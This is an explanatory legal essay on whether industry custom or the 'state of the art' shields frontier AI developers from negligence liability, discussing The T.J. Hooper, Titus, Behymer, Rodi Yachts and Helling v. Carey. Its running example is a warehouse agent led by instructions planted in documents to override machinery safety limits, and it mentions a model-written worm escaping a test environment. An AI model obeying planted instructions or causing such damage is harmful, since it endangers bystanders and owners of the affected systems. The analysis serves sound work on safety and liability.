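# Industry custom and the state of the art as the negligence standard for AI developers

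## How negligence law uses custom and the state of the art

Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) under which a person or company must pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. It covers car crashes, surgical errors and burst pipes, and it also applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Because these companies are few and build their systems by similar methods, they may well omit the same safety measures. This raises the question of whether a developer can be negligent for omitting a precaution that every other leading developer also omits.

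In an ordinary American negligence case, an AI developer can defend itself by pointing to industry custom, meaning what firms in the same business ordinarily do, or to the state of the art, a looser phrase that sometimes means the best anyone could have done. Either argument may persuade a jury. But outside a few settings such as medicine, the jury can find the developer negligent even if every other firm did the same thing.

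### What a plaintiff has to prove

New Jersey Courts lists the usual elements of negligence: a duty of care, breach of that duty, proximate cause and actual damages. A duty of care is a legal obligation to be careful towards the plaintiff. Breach is conduct below the standard of care, the level of care the law requires. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between the two is not too remote or unforeseeable. The plaintiff must also have suffered actual damage. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket, but nobody has a negligence claim. Choi adds that courts often dismiss claims for purely financial losses, such as lost profits, which could leave some victims of an AI failure without a claim.

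Negligence law reaches AI developers without any AI statute because the duty of care is broad, and that duty is rarely in dispute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property, and that a company owes it to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, customer or not. Judges in each state made most of this law, though legislatures can change it. In one of the article's hypothetical cases, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company could be liable under existing law if it had failed to take reasonable precautions. How courts would handle the details was much less clear, because in May 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any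 case law on developers of general-purpose models.

Custom is relevant to breach, the question of whether the defendant took reasonable care. Courts compare the defendant's conduct with that of a hypothetical reasonable person in the same circumstances. The test is objective, so sincere effort is no defence. *The American Negligence Rule* (Grady, 2019) retells the early English case on this point, *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). A man built a hayrick that was liable to catch fire, and when his neighbour warned him, he said "he would chance it". After the fire had destroyed the neighbour's cottages, he argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted to the best of his own judgment. The court rejected this argument and held him to the caution of a prudent man.

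Choi imagines a "reasonably prudent AI modeler" whose knowledge would be required of unpaid hobbyists and paid experts alike. Neither could plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but neither would have to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. Choi also describes a historical shift from ordinary care (how people usually behave) to reasonable care (how they should behave). If the law still required only ordinary care, it could hardly demand a precaution that no developer takes.

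### The Hand formula and the untaken precaution

Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, gave the best-known account of how to judge a missing precaution. The barge *Anna C* had broken loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sunk. Her attendant had left the evening before and had no excuse for staying away. With him aboard to raise the alarm, nearby tugs could have kept her afloat. Hand held that the barge's owner had to bear part of the loss from the sinking. The owner's duty, he wrote, depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if

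B < P × L.

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells an AI agent that warehouses use to run their machinery. Outsiders can plant instructions in documents that the agent reads. The developer could have required a person to confirm any command that overrides a safety limit, at a cost of $2 million a year in engineering and lost convenience. Without that step, there is a 5% chance each year of an accident that would do $100 million of damage, so the expected harm is $5 million a year. If confirmation would prevent all of it, the omission is negligent, because $2 million is less than $5 million. If confirmation would only lower the chance from 5% to 4%, it would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year, and the developer could reasonably leave it out. The precaution's cost is always compared with the harm it would have prevented, estimated from the circumstances before the accident.

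This calculation doesn't include what rival developers do, but their conduct can be evidence about its inputs. If no developer asks for confirmation, perhaps the step makes the product unusable and the true B is far above $2 million, or perhaps nobody had reason to think that P was as high as 5%. It may also be that the people injured have no dealings with the developer, and that a firm that adds an inconvenient safety step loses customers to firms that don't. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that one company's poor practice weakens the others' incentive to be careful. The shared omission alone doesn't show which explanation is right. For frontier AI, the numbers would also be contestable, since the most serious accidents have little history from which to estimate P.

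The formula also shows why a plaintiff must usually name an untaken precaution, meaning a specific step the defendant should have taken but didn't. If the plaintiff says only that "the model was unsafe," the court has no precaution whose cost it can estimate. It also can't apply the but-for test of causation, which depends on whether the harm would still have happened with the precaution in place. Grady collects cases in which defendants won without a full trial because the plaintiff had identified no such precaution. Some accidents are exceptions because the event itself suggests carelessness, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse onto a pedestrian. It is doubtful that a harmful output from an AI model suggests carelessness in the same way, since a model can produce one despite careful work.

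The precaution a plaintiff names must not be too burdensome. In *Parsons v. Crown Disposal Co.* (1997), another of Grady's examples, a noisy rubbish truck frightened a horse, which threw its rider. The rider proposed different collection hours, warning signs and published schedules. The California Supreme Court found these too burdensome and ruled for the company. A plaintiff suing an AI developer therefore has to choose the precaution carefully. A demand for "more testing" is vague, and a demand that the company never release the model may look too burdensome, but a jury can weigh a proposal for a confirmation step on dangerous commands.

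### What custom can prove

A court can treat custom as evidence for the jury to weigh, treat it as conclusive, or keep it from the jury.

In ordinary negligence cases, compliance with custom is evidence that the defendant was not negligent, but it does not rule out a finding of negligence. Open Casebook quotes this rule from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the common law, and New Mexico's model jury instruction, available on NMOneSource, contains the same rule. The California Court of Appeal likewise held that custom does not set the legal standard of care but can help jurors decide whether the defendant met it. The leading authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision about tugboats without working radios, which established that an entire industry can lag behind reasonable care. The idea is older than that case. In *Carroll Towing*,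 Judge Learned Hand cited an 1843 decision that held a schooner liable for breaking adrift with nobody aboard, even though leaving ships unattended was the custom of that harbour. But Hand left open whether custom should determine if an attendant could be absent at night.

Custom usually helps a plaintiff more than a defendant. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. A precaution that most competitors already take is plainly workable, and the defendant had ample opportunity to learn of it. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), which Lumen Learning's *Use of Custom* reproduces, a jury awarded a tenant $240,000 after a glass bathtub door shattered, and the appeal concerned his proof of custom. For AI developers, omitting a safety measure becomes legally riskier as more rivals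 adopt it. Following common practice helps a developer less, because the plaintiff can still argue that the practice itself was careless.

Courts treat custom as conclusive, or nearly so, when they apply the professional standard, a rule used mainly in medicine that defines due care by the profession's customary practice. Choi thinks this rule is arguably a better fit for AI because practices are changing fast and experts disagree. The rule is weakening even in medicine. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* reports that the American Law Institute's 2024 restatement of medical malpractice adopted a "reasonable physician" test, which customary practice informs but does not determine.

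Judges may exclude evidence of custom in strict product liability, where a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without any proof of carelessness. If care is not at issue, evidence that other manufacturers behaved the same way may only distract the jury. Courts disagree about when to exclude it. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corporation*, a case about equipment in pickup trucks, the California Court of Appeal rejected both a line of decisions that always excluded such evidence and a decision that suggested always admitting it. According to Past Paper Hero's summary, *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp*, the state's Supreme Court held in 2018 that a manufacturer may not use custom to show that it acted reasonably, though the same evidence may be admitted for other purposes. If someone sues an AI developer for both negligence and strict liability, the developer could therefore be allowed to use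 custom to show reasonable care against the negligence claim but not against the strict liability claim. That assumes the court treats the AI system as a product, which was unsettled when van der Merwe and colleagues wrote.

### Three meanings of "state of the art"

The phrase "state of the art" causes trouble because people use it to mean different things. In the warehouse example, assume that no rival developer requires confirmation of dangerous commands and that security researchers published the planted-instruction attack a year before the accident.

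| Sense of "state of the art" | Test | The warehouse developer |
|---|---|---|
| Customary | What do firms in the business ordinarily do? | Meets it: no rival requires confirmation |
| Technically feasible | What could a firm have built at the time? | Fails it: a confirmation step is ordinary software |
| Scientific knowledge | What did the best available science know about the danger? | Fails it: researchers had published the attack |

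So the developer could truthfully tell a jury that its product was state of the art, and the plaintiff's expert could truthfully deny it. If instead nobody had discovered the attack, the developer would meet the knowledge test even though a cheap fix existed. If the attack were well known but nobody had found a technical fix, the developer would fail the knowledge test but meet the feasibility test. The plaintiff would then have to name some other precaution, such as a warning or a limit on which machines the agent may control.

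Ordinary negligence instructions do not separate these senses. Grady notes that California's instruction for defective product designs lists the feasibility of a safer alternative design "at the time of manufacture", but that negligence has no similar list. Courts consider knowledge when they ask what was foreseeable. In *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks Co.* (1856), an extraordinary frost blocked the plugs on a new system of fire hydrants, and a pipe flooded the plaintiff's house. Although clearing ice off the plugs would have been cheap, the court set aside the jury's verdict for the plaintiff because the company had no experience of such cold and could not reasonably foresee the failure. Grady adds that a hydraulic engineer would have known better, but that the court did not hold the company's employees to an engineer's knowledge. A frontier developer would have difficulty using that excuse.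 Choi suggests that the law might expect an AI modeler to have the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning.

### Who decides

The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty and whether the plaintiff has enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find a breach. If so, the jury decides whether the defendant breached the duty. Experts explain technical practice, and a plaintiff can lose before trial if the claim requires expert testimony on the standard of care and the plaintiff has none.

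A baseball case illustrates these roles. In 2011 a foul ball flew through an unfenced opening in a high school dugout in Iowa and fractured a visiting player's skull. The player argued that the school should have installed a protective fence or screen. His expert testified that a standards body had recommended in 2000 that fencing cover the entire opening of dugouts like this one. The trial judge barred the school from presenting evidence about other dugouts in its conference, and the jury found for the player, though it put 30% of the fault on him. On appeal, Justice Wiggins (2017), in *Ludman v. Davenport Assumption High School*, wrote that the school owed a duty and that the evidence supported the verdict. But the Iowa Supreme Court ordered a new trial, partly because the jury should have heard the evidence of custom. An AI developer could rely on the same principle. In general, it may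 show the jury what its competitors do, even when a published standard recommends more, though that evidence would not settle the case.

Jurors get little guidance on what to do with such evidence. Under the New York instruction that Grady quotes, negligence is a failure to use the care that "a reasonably prudent person would have used under the same circumstances". The Massachusetts model instruction, *General Negligence*, adds that a person should take greater precautions as the risk of harm increases. Judges do not give jurors the Hand formula in ordinary negligence cases. *Carroll Towing* and *The T.J. Hooper* were both admiralty cases, which judges try without a jury, and Grady considers them misleading guides to what juries do. In his account, judges readily throw out claims for precautions that cost too much or risks that nobody could foresee, but they very rarely rule that a defendant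 was negligent. Between those limits jurors have almost total discretion, and they may forgive conduct that fails a cost-benefit test. They may also give custom more weight than it would have under the formula. In experiments, lay people who had information about both custom and cost relied more on custom.

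## The T.J. Hooper and the tugboats without working radios

Lawyers usually trace the rule that a whole industry can be careless to *The T.J. Hooper*, a dispute over two sunken coal barges. The case is a mainstay of first-year torts courses, as Hurwitz and Lu (2026) note in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, and Epstein (1992) titled his theory and history of custom in tort law *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*. The trial judge and the appeals court both ruled against the owner of the tugboats, but they disagreed about what other tug owners did. The appeals judges also could have decided the case more easily, without the sentence that made it famous.

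### The storm of March 1928

The facts come from Judge Coxe's 1931 trial opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*, in the Southern District of New York, and Learned Hand's 1932 opinion on appeal, in the Second Circuit. On March 7, 1928, the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, for ports in New York and New England. Each pulled three barges of coal, strung out over half a mile. One company owned both tugs, and another owned the last barge in each line, *Northern 30* behind the *Hooper* and *Northern 17* behind the *Montrose*. At about midnight on March 8, in fair weather, the tows passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By noon the next day both were near Atlantic City in a gale. *Northern 17* sank early on March 10 and *Northern 30* that afternoon, after the tugs had taken off both crews.

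The government broadcast weather forecasts from Arlington at ten in the morning and ten in the evening. The morning forecast on March 8 was mild, with a fair night and winds from the east and southeast "increasing Friday", the next day. The evening forecast was worse, with the wind "becoming fresh to strong". Hand conceded that this hardly predicted a gale that reached 56 miles an hour at one point. But the two tugs received neither forecast. The *Hooper*'s radio belonged to her captain and was practically useless before she left port, and the captain of the *Montrose* had a home-made set that didn't work properly either.

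Four other tugs had left the Virginia Capes on the same afternoon, each with three loaded barges. All four (the *Mars*, the *Waltham*, the *Menominee* and the *A. L. Walker*) put into the breakwater on March 8. Three of their captains testified that they had heard radio reports. But the captain of the *Waltham* admitted that seeing two tugs go in ahead of him had influenced him considerably, and the captain of the *Menominee* had seen three go in, so the captains' judgments were not quite independent. Hand still thought those judgments were unusually good evidence, because courts rarely hear from impartial experts who formed their opinions in the same circumstances and acted on them at the time. If the morning forecast was enough to send four tows into shelter, the evening one should have settled any doubt.

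Apart from the radios, Coxe found nothing wrong with how the captains had handled the tugs. The barometer had been normal until they were past the breakwater, and the only worrying sign was a ring around the moon. By the time the storm broke, turning back would have been harder on the barges. Coxe therefore wrote that the negligence charge would fail unless the tugs had a duty to carry working radios. In the terms of the previous section, a working radio was the untaken precaution, and the captain of the *Montrose* supplied the proof of causation by saying that he "certainly would have gone into Breakwater" if he had heard the reports.

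The tug owner argued, with some merit, that the barges had sunk through their own defects. *Northern 17* was overloaded, *Northern 30* had been leaking since she left port, and the pumps failed on both. Hand agreed that sound barges would probably have survived the gale, but he still held the tugs liable because a captain should not expose his tow to every danger that a sound one would survive. The cargo owners could recover from both the tugs and the barges, while the barge owner recovered only half its loss.

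### Ninety per cent of the tugs, or one company

No statute settled whether the tugs needed radios, so both courts had to look elsewhere for the standard. The federal radio law applied only to steamers licensed to carry, or carrying, fifty or more people. Hand added that it required a transmitter for calling for help, not a receiver for hearing forecasts.

Judge Coxe, in the Southern District of New York, relied on custom to find that the tug owner had a duty to supply effective radios. The captain of the *Menominee*, who testified for the owner, said that 90% of the tugs working along the coast had radios and that he regarded a radio as necessary equipment. Coxe concluded that the use of radio amounted "almost to a universal practice". Courts commonly use custom in this way, against a defendant who falls below it. The case is cited as a limit on the custom defence because the appeals court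 did not simply adopt Coxe's reasoning.

The Second Circuit upheld the judgment but rejected the finding that tug owners generally equipped their tugs with radios. Hand wrote, "One line alone did it," and added that the other owners relied on their crews, if they relied on anything.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two judges counted different things. Coxe counted tugs with a radio aboard, whoever had bought it, and acknowledged that many of the sets were the captains' own. Hand counted companies that supplied radios and kept them in repair. Quite possibly, nine tugs in ten carried a radio while only one company supplied its tugs with them. The evidence was also thin. The 90% figure was one captain's estimate, and Coxe was inconsistent about that captain's tug, reporting his testimony that the company had equipped it but then listing its radio among those the captains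 owned.

A lawsuit against an AI developer could easily produce the same dispute. Suppose engineers at most companies, on their own initiative, test an AI agent with a few planted instructions before release, but only one company requires the test and records the results. A plaintiff would describe the test as nearly universal, and the developer would reply that almost no company has such a policy. Both descriptions would be accurate, so the judge or jury would have to choose between them before using custom as evidence.

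### The sentence about lagging, and the reason for the decision

Hand found that most owners did not supply radios, then considered whether that was enough to defeat the claim. He admitted that courts sometimes treated the general practice of a trade as the standard of diligence, and that his own court had encouraged the idea. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that common prudence is never strictly the measure of reasonable prudence, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices. He concluded that courts, rather than the industry, must decide what is required, and that some precautions are so imperative that an industry's universal disregard of them is no excuse.

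Lawyers often quote that passage, but the next few lines, which contain the reason the tug owner lost, get less attention. Hand wrote that there was "no custom at all as to receiving sets", since some tugs had them and some did not. In such a case, the court "need not pause". When some owners had thought the device necessary, the court could at least say that they were right and the others "too slack".

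Strictly speaking, Hand's remark about a whole industry was dictum, a statement that the court did not need for its result and that later courts need not follow, because the tug owner had no uniform practice to cite in its defense. But Hand cited four earlier decisions for the principle, two of them from the US Supreme Court, so it does not depend on the *Hooper*. The case is still not an example of a court faulting an entire industry for lacking a precaution.

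The difference matters for AI. In the previous section's warehouse example, an agent could override safety limits on machinery without a person's confirmation. If one frontier developer required that confirmation and its rivals did not, someone injured by a rival's agent could use Hand's narrower reasoning to argue that the cautious company was right. If no developer required it, the plaintiff would need the broader principle. Hand stated that principle eloquently in the tug case, but the facts of that case would be a poor match.

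Read literally, even the narrower reasoning would let the most cautious firm in any business set the standard for everyone else, however wasteful its precautions. But Hand had already explained why this precaution was worth taking. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable if someone kept it in repair. It gave warnings that a captain could get in no other way, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges was especially exposed to bad weather, though Hand expressly left aside what other vessels might need. He was weighing the factors in the Hand formula, which he would not write down for another fifteen years. The one company's radios mainly showed that the precaution was feasible.

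Hand also relied on the wrong date. He wrote in 1932 that an adequate radio "can now be got at small cost", but the barges had sunk in 1928. Coxe was more careful and found that radio broadcasting was not new or untried in March 1928. Hand's slip probably didn't matter, since plenty of tugs already had radios, but a similar slip could decide an AI case because a safety technique may go from a research paper to a standard component within months. A developer should be judged by the techniques it could have used when it released the system, not by those on sale at the time of the trial.

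Coxe tried the case without a jury, under admiralty procedure, and Hand reweighed the testimony himself, including testimony about how much water was in one of the barges when she left port. Both judges also held the tugs "unseaworthy", or unfit for the service they had undertaken, a maritime concept that overlaps with negligence but is not identical to it. So when Hand wrote that courts must say what is required, he was describing what judges did in that case. In an ordinary negligence trial, jurors decide what is required. *The T.J. Hooper* is good authority that jurors may find a common practice careless, but it is not evidence of how often they will.

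### From an unbending test to a piece of evidence

Forty-two years earlier, Pennsylvania had applied the opposite rule in *Titus v. Bradford* (1890), a case about the death of a brakeman on a narrow-gauge railroad. The railroad carried standard-gauge car bodies on narrow-gauge trucks, the wheeled frames under a car. Where the parts did not fit, workers filled the gap with hardwood blocks fastened with telegraph wire. One witness "had his doubts" about this practice, but the plaintiff's own witnesses agreed that it was a normal part of the business, and the defence showed that at least two other narrow-gauge railroads did the same.

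Justice Mitchell held that the judge should have directed a verdict for the railroad. Even proof that the practice was dangerous would not have proved negligence, he wrote, because "the unbending test of negligence" was "the ordinary usage of the business". Jurors could not find the usual way negligent even if they were thoroughly convinced that a safer one existed. Their task was to judge individuals, and letting them judge whole trades would allow them to "dictate the customs or control the business of the community". The plaintiff also had to prove that the railroad's method was unusual.

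Under that rule, an AI developer would have a complete defence whenever its competitors omitted the same precaution. The judge would have to keep the claim from the jury even if the plaintiff produced expert testimony and a memo in which the developer's own engineers recommended the precaution.

The US Supreme Court took the other view in another brakeman's case, *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer* (1903). In February 1899, at Big Sandy, Texas, a conductor ordered Behymer onto the roofs of standing freight cars to release the brakes. Everyone there knew the roofs were covered with ice. The engine picked up the cars, moved off and stopped suddenly. The jerk threw Behymer off balance, his trousers caught on a projecting nail, and he fell between the cars. The railroad asked the trial judge to rule that its liability depended on whether it had handled the train in the usual way. The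 judge instead asked the jury whether the crew had used ordinary care, and Behymer won.

Justice Holmes called the point a commonplace of the law. "What usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be ..." he wrote, but reasonable prudence fixes what ought to be done, whether or not people usually meet that standard. He cited *Wabash Railway Co. v. McDaniels*, a Supreme Court decision older than *Titus*. Federal and Pennsylvania judges therefore held opposite views at the same time, each apparently confident that theirs was settled, so one rule did not simply replace the other.

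Holmes also gave a narrower reason that may be more useful to plaintiffs than the aphorism. He accepted that freight trains bump and jerk, and that nobody can ordinarily complain of it. But the crew knew about the ice and the man on the roof, and a jury could find that those facts called for an easy stop. Usual practices are designed for usual conditions, so if an AI developer's own tests had shown that its new agent obeyed planted instructions far more often than earlier models did, it would be a weak defence that the developer took the same precautions as rivals with less vulnerable agents. The plaintiff would have to show only that this developer knew of a danger for which the usual practice was not meant, not that the whole industry was careless.

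The modern rule quoted in the previous section, section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, is essentially Holmes's position. A comment on it gives a modest reason for admitting evidence of custom, which is that by following custom a person confirms that he or she "has behaved in an ordinary way". Ordinary behaviour is often reasonable, so a plaintiff who calls it careless needs to explain why. Hurwitz and Lu found a similar attitude in their survey of technology cases, where compliance with a standard was almost never conclusive.

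In *Doe v. USA Swimming* (2022), the trial judge used California's standard jury instruction on custom, CACI 413, to let jurors "consider customs or practices in the community" when they judged how reasonable USA Swimming's conduct had been. The plaintiff objected, and she also wanted the judge to give the jury examples of reasonable measures, such as teaching swimmers and their parents how to avoid abuse. The California Court of Appeal upheld the judge on both points and considered her proposed list too specific. In a California suit against an AI developer, the judge could likewise mention custom to the jury and leave the plaintiff's lawyers to argue for the missing precaution themselves.

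### When an industry's practice deserves deference

Justice Mitchell had reason to worry about juries. Jurors see one accident, one victim and one device that would have helped, but not the other devices the company might have bought to prevent other accidents, or the customers who would have gone without the product at a higher price. People in the business know more about these tradeoffs, and a common practice may reflect some of what they know. Another jury might also demand something different next year. But knowing what a precaution costs doesn't give a company any reason to care about the people the precaution would protect.

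Judge Richard Posner tried to separate good customs from bad ones in the Seventh Circuit's *Rodi Yachts Incorporated v. National Marine Incorporated* (1993). In April 1988 a National Marine barge broke loose from a dock on the Chicago Sanitary and Ship Canal, hit another dock and two boats, and did a little over $100,000 of damage. The owners of the damaged property had no dealings with National Marine or with the company that operated the first dock. In such a case, Posner wrote, the rule from *The T.J. Hooper* is "obviously sound". Strangers can't take their business elsewhere or demand a discount for the risk. Unless they sue, the industry doesn't pay for their injuries, so its customary level of care may be too low.

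Customers are in a different position, because a company that endangers them may lose them or have to charge less to make up for the danger. Posner reasoned that the market then sets a standard of care that reflects what both sides want. He wrote that one could argue the law's main job is to make sure companies meet the standard their customers expect, but he did not announce this as a rule. The court also did not decide what the defendants owed to strangers, since the appeal concerned only how the barge owner and the dock operator should divide the damages.

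Posner gave custom a great deal of weight in that dispute. By custom, the barge owner, National Marine, tied up the barge and the dock operator inspected the ropes. This dock received a barge about once a year and employed nobody who could inspect the ropes. National Marine was still entitled to expect inspections, because it had no reason to suppose that the dock ignored the custom. If each company had to guard against the other's failures, they would duplicate precautions needlessly. The dock operator could have warned National Marine, perhaps with a phone call that Posner imagined costing 20 cents. The court sent the case back for proper findings and told the trial judge to concentrate on whether each company had followed the custom. Judge Wood agreed with the outcome but was uneasy about dividing fault by comparing what prevention would have cost each side.

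AI developers also divide work with other companies. One company trains a model, and another builds it into a product and decides what the product may control. If custom leaves it to the second company to limit the product's access to machinery, the developer can reasonably complain when it doesn't. On Posner's account, that custom is good evidence of how the two companies should share a loss, but much weaker evidence that their combined precautions were enough to protect a passer-by.

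The older cases, including the one Posner relied on, don't fit this distinction very well. The owner of the lost barges was a customer of the tug company and sued under a towing contract. By Posner's reasoning, the owner could have paid more for a tug with a working radio or hired the one line that supplied radios, and the court could have left the matter to the market. Hand overrode the industry's practice anyway. The two brakemen also had contracts with their railroads, but Pennsylvania's judges deferred to custom in one case and the Supreme Court did not in the other.

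One possible answer is that a market can only price a precaution that customers can see. A barge owner in 1928 may not have known which captains had working radios. Similarly, businesses that buy AI systems can see the price and try out the product, but they can't easily tell how hard the developer looked for dangerous behaviour before release. Where customers can't see the precautions, custom deserves less deference even in a customer's lawsuit.

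Strangers have the clearest case, and frontier AI could injure many of them at once. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical computer worm written by an AI model. Most owners of the damaged machines might never have used that model.

### A precaution that no firm will take alone

The warehouse example can show how each company in an industry might sensibly omit a precaution that is worth having. Confirmation of dangerous commands costs the developer $2 million a year and prevents $5 million of expected harm. Suppose that only $1 million of that harm would fall on the warehouses that buy the agent, and the other $4 million would fall on strangers, such as the owners of neighbouring buildings that might catch fire. The warehouses understand the risk and will pay up to $1 million a year more for a safer agent.

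If strangers could never sue, the developer would lose $1 million a year by adding the step. Its competitors face the same figures, so none of them adds it. With five developers, society bears $25 million of expected harm a year that it could avoid for $10 million. In general, if *s* is the share of the harm that falls on customers, a precaution goes missing in this way whenever

s × P × L < B < P × L.

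Here the figures are $1 million, $2 million and $5 million. The step was worth its cost, even though none of the developers took it.

Liability can close the gap, to an extent that depends on how courts treat custom. Let *q* be the chance that a jury finds a developer negligent for omitting the step even though every other developer omits it too. Omitting the step then costs the developer $1 million in lower prices plus *q* times $4 million in expected damages.

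| Effect of custom in court | Yearly cost of omitting the step | Yearly cost of adding it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defence, as in *Titus* (q = 0) | $1 million | $2 million | Omit |
| Evidence that nearly always persuades juries (q = 0.1) | $1.4 million | $2 million | Omit |
| Evidence that persuades half of juries (q = 0.5) | $3 million | $2 million | Add |
| No help to the developer (q = 1) | $5 million | $2 million | Add |

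The developers change their behaviour once *q* passes one in four. A rule that custom is only evidence may therefore achieve nothing if jurors almost always accept that evidence. In the experiments mentioned in the previous section, lay people relied heavily on custom, which is some reason to worry that jurors will do so.

Posner thought the customs of the barge trade were sound partly because barge and dock companies already faced lawsuits from strangers, and so had an incentive to prevent accidents cheaply. If courts treated custom as a complete defence, the companies would also lose that incentive, and their customs would no longer deserve the courts' deference.

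The figures also show why each developer would prefer that a rival add the step first, or that nobody add it. When *q* is 0.1, a developer that adds the step on its own is $600,000 a year worse off. Its decision also splits the industry's practice, which gives plaintiffs Hand's narrower argument against every other developer. If that raises *q* to 0.5 for the others, adding the step becomes cheaper for them than leaving it out.

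This reasoning assumes that injured strangers can trace the accident to the developer, sue and collect in full, but many could not. A developer might not have the money to pay for a catastrophe, and, given Choi's point about purely financial losses, some victims would have no claim. Both problems reduce the damages a developer can expect to pay and make omitting a precaution more attractive, whatever the courts decide about custom.

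The example also assumes that the precaution works. If warehouse staff get so many confirmation requests that they approve them all without reading, the step prevents very little and the developers were right to leave it out. The developers might know this from experience when an outside expert does not, which is the best argument for listening to an industry. A court can listen without deferring, because the developer can call witnesses to explain why the step fails and can produce its test results. Jurors who have heard that evidence don't need to infer an explanation from the fact that other developers also leave the step out.

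The precautions people take for their own safety can also be useful evidence. On many of the coastal tugs, the captains had bought radios with their own money, though their employers had not. Hand thought the sets on the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* were partly toys, which limits how much the purchases show, but the captains, unlike the owners, were on board during storms. A plaintiff would have similar evidence against a developer that made its own engineers confirm dangerous commands on its internal systems but sold customers an agent without that step.

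## Helling v. Carey and professions that set their own standard

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held two eye doctors negligent for omitting a test that ophthalmologists did not routinely give to patients of the plaintiff's age. The ruling went against an entire profession, a step Learned Hand did not have to take with the tug industry four decades earlier in *The T.J. Hooper*, because one company had already supplied its tugs with radios. *Helling* was especially surprising because American courts normally judge doctors by their profession's own customs.

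### How the professional standard works

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) writes that under the professional standard, jurors decide only whether the doctor departed from the field's customary practices. Unlike jurors in an ordinary negligence trial, they may not ask whether those practices are reasonable.

Several other rules support this one. Jurors don't know what ophthalmologists usually do, so a plaintiff normally needs an expert witness to tell them, unless the mistake is obvious to anyone. Many states require malpractice plaintiffs to file a certificate of merit signed by a member of the profession. A doctor may follow a minority school of thought about a treatment even if most colleagues dislike it. But a doctor can't avoid liability by having patients waive it.

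The usual justification is that even good doctors lose patients and good lawyers lose cases. Jurors who see only the bad outcome may blame the professional too readily, and if they do so often enough, people may stop providing a service that everyone needs. Choi rejects the idea that doctors earned the rule through their prestige, since courts developed it when medicine and law had little prestige and much infighting. He also denies that the rule is simply a stricter standard for skilled people, because a profession may expect more of its members than a jury would in some respects and less in others. He accepts the criticism that a "conspiracy of silence" among colleagues can protect bad practitioners.

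Under a professional standard for AI developers, the injured person in the warehouse example would lose if experts agreed that no developer required a person to confirm dangerous commands. That would be true however small the burden of adding the step, as under the old Pennsylvania rule in *Titus*.

### A pressure test for patients under forty

Barbara Helling first saw Dr. Thomas Carey and Dr. Robert Laughlin in 1959 about her short-sightedness and got contact lenses. She came back in September 1963 because the lenses irritated her eyes, and made nine more visits by October 1968. The doctors blamed the lenses until the last visit, when Carey measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time. She had glaucoma, in which fluid pressure builds up inside the eye and damages the optic nerve, usually with few symptoms until the damage is extensive and permanent. At 32, she had essentially lost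 her peripheral vision, and her central vision had shrunk to about 5 by 10 degrees. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or longer.

Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, though it did require a test if a patient's symptoms suggested glaucoma. Carey testified that glaucoma affected about one in 25,000 people under 40, or fewer, and 2% to 3% of people over 40. The jury found for the doctors. Helling appealed, arguing that the judge's instructions had prevented her from telling the jury that the profession's standard was inadequate.

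The Supreme Court of Washington quoted Justice Holmes's sentence about what is usually done and Hand's passage about a calling that lags. It then held that reasonable prudence required the test whatever other ophthalmologists did, and that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law. It sent the case back to the trial court only to determine damages. Judges very rarely decide breach in a plaintiff's favour themselves instead of leaving it to the jury, as Grady observed of ordinary negligence cases, and here the court did so after the jury had found for the defendants.

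The court stressed that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, but it didn't compare costs and benefits. It wrote that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as people over 40. This treatment of the odds was weak, because if the rarity of a harm didn't matter, doctors would have to test every patient for every disease.

The Hand formula gives a better argument for the result. Suppose that each test costs $10, always finds the disease, and allows doctors to save the patient's sight. Finding one case among younger patients then costs

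25,000 × $10 = $250,000.

Among patients over 40, the cost is between about $330 and $500, so the profession had a good reason to start with older patients. But $250,000 may still be less than the value of a young woman's sight, in which case the test is worth giving at both ages.

That argument depends heavily on the test's accuracy. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of healthy patients, doctors would send about 1,250 people for further examination to find one case. The test could also miss the disease. *Gates v. Jensen*, a glaucoma case the same court decided five years later, included evidence that a patient's eye pressure in the early stages could swing between normal and clearly abnormal within a day. Helling's doctors, or an expert testifying for them, might have used such facts to defend the profession's practice. The court's belief that the test left "no doubt" shows the danger of letting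 judges settle a technical question without a full hearing.

A plaintiff suing an AI developer could use *Helling* as a rare example of a court overriding a practice that experts on both sides had described as standard. The plaintiff's case would be strongest if the missing precaution, like the eye test, was inexpensive, harmless, reliable, and directed at a severe, irreversible injury. Many proposed AI precautions would only partly fit this description. A developer can cheaply run an automated check for planted instructions, but a clean result doesn't prove that an agent will resist every future attack. A confirmation step inconveniences users every day. These differences don't excuse a developer for omitting a precaution, but they make it harder to call the omission negligent without weighing evidence about it.

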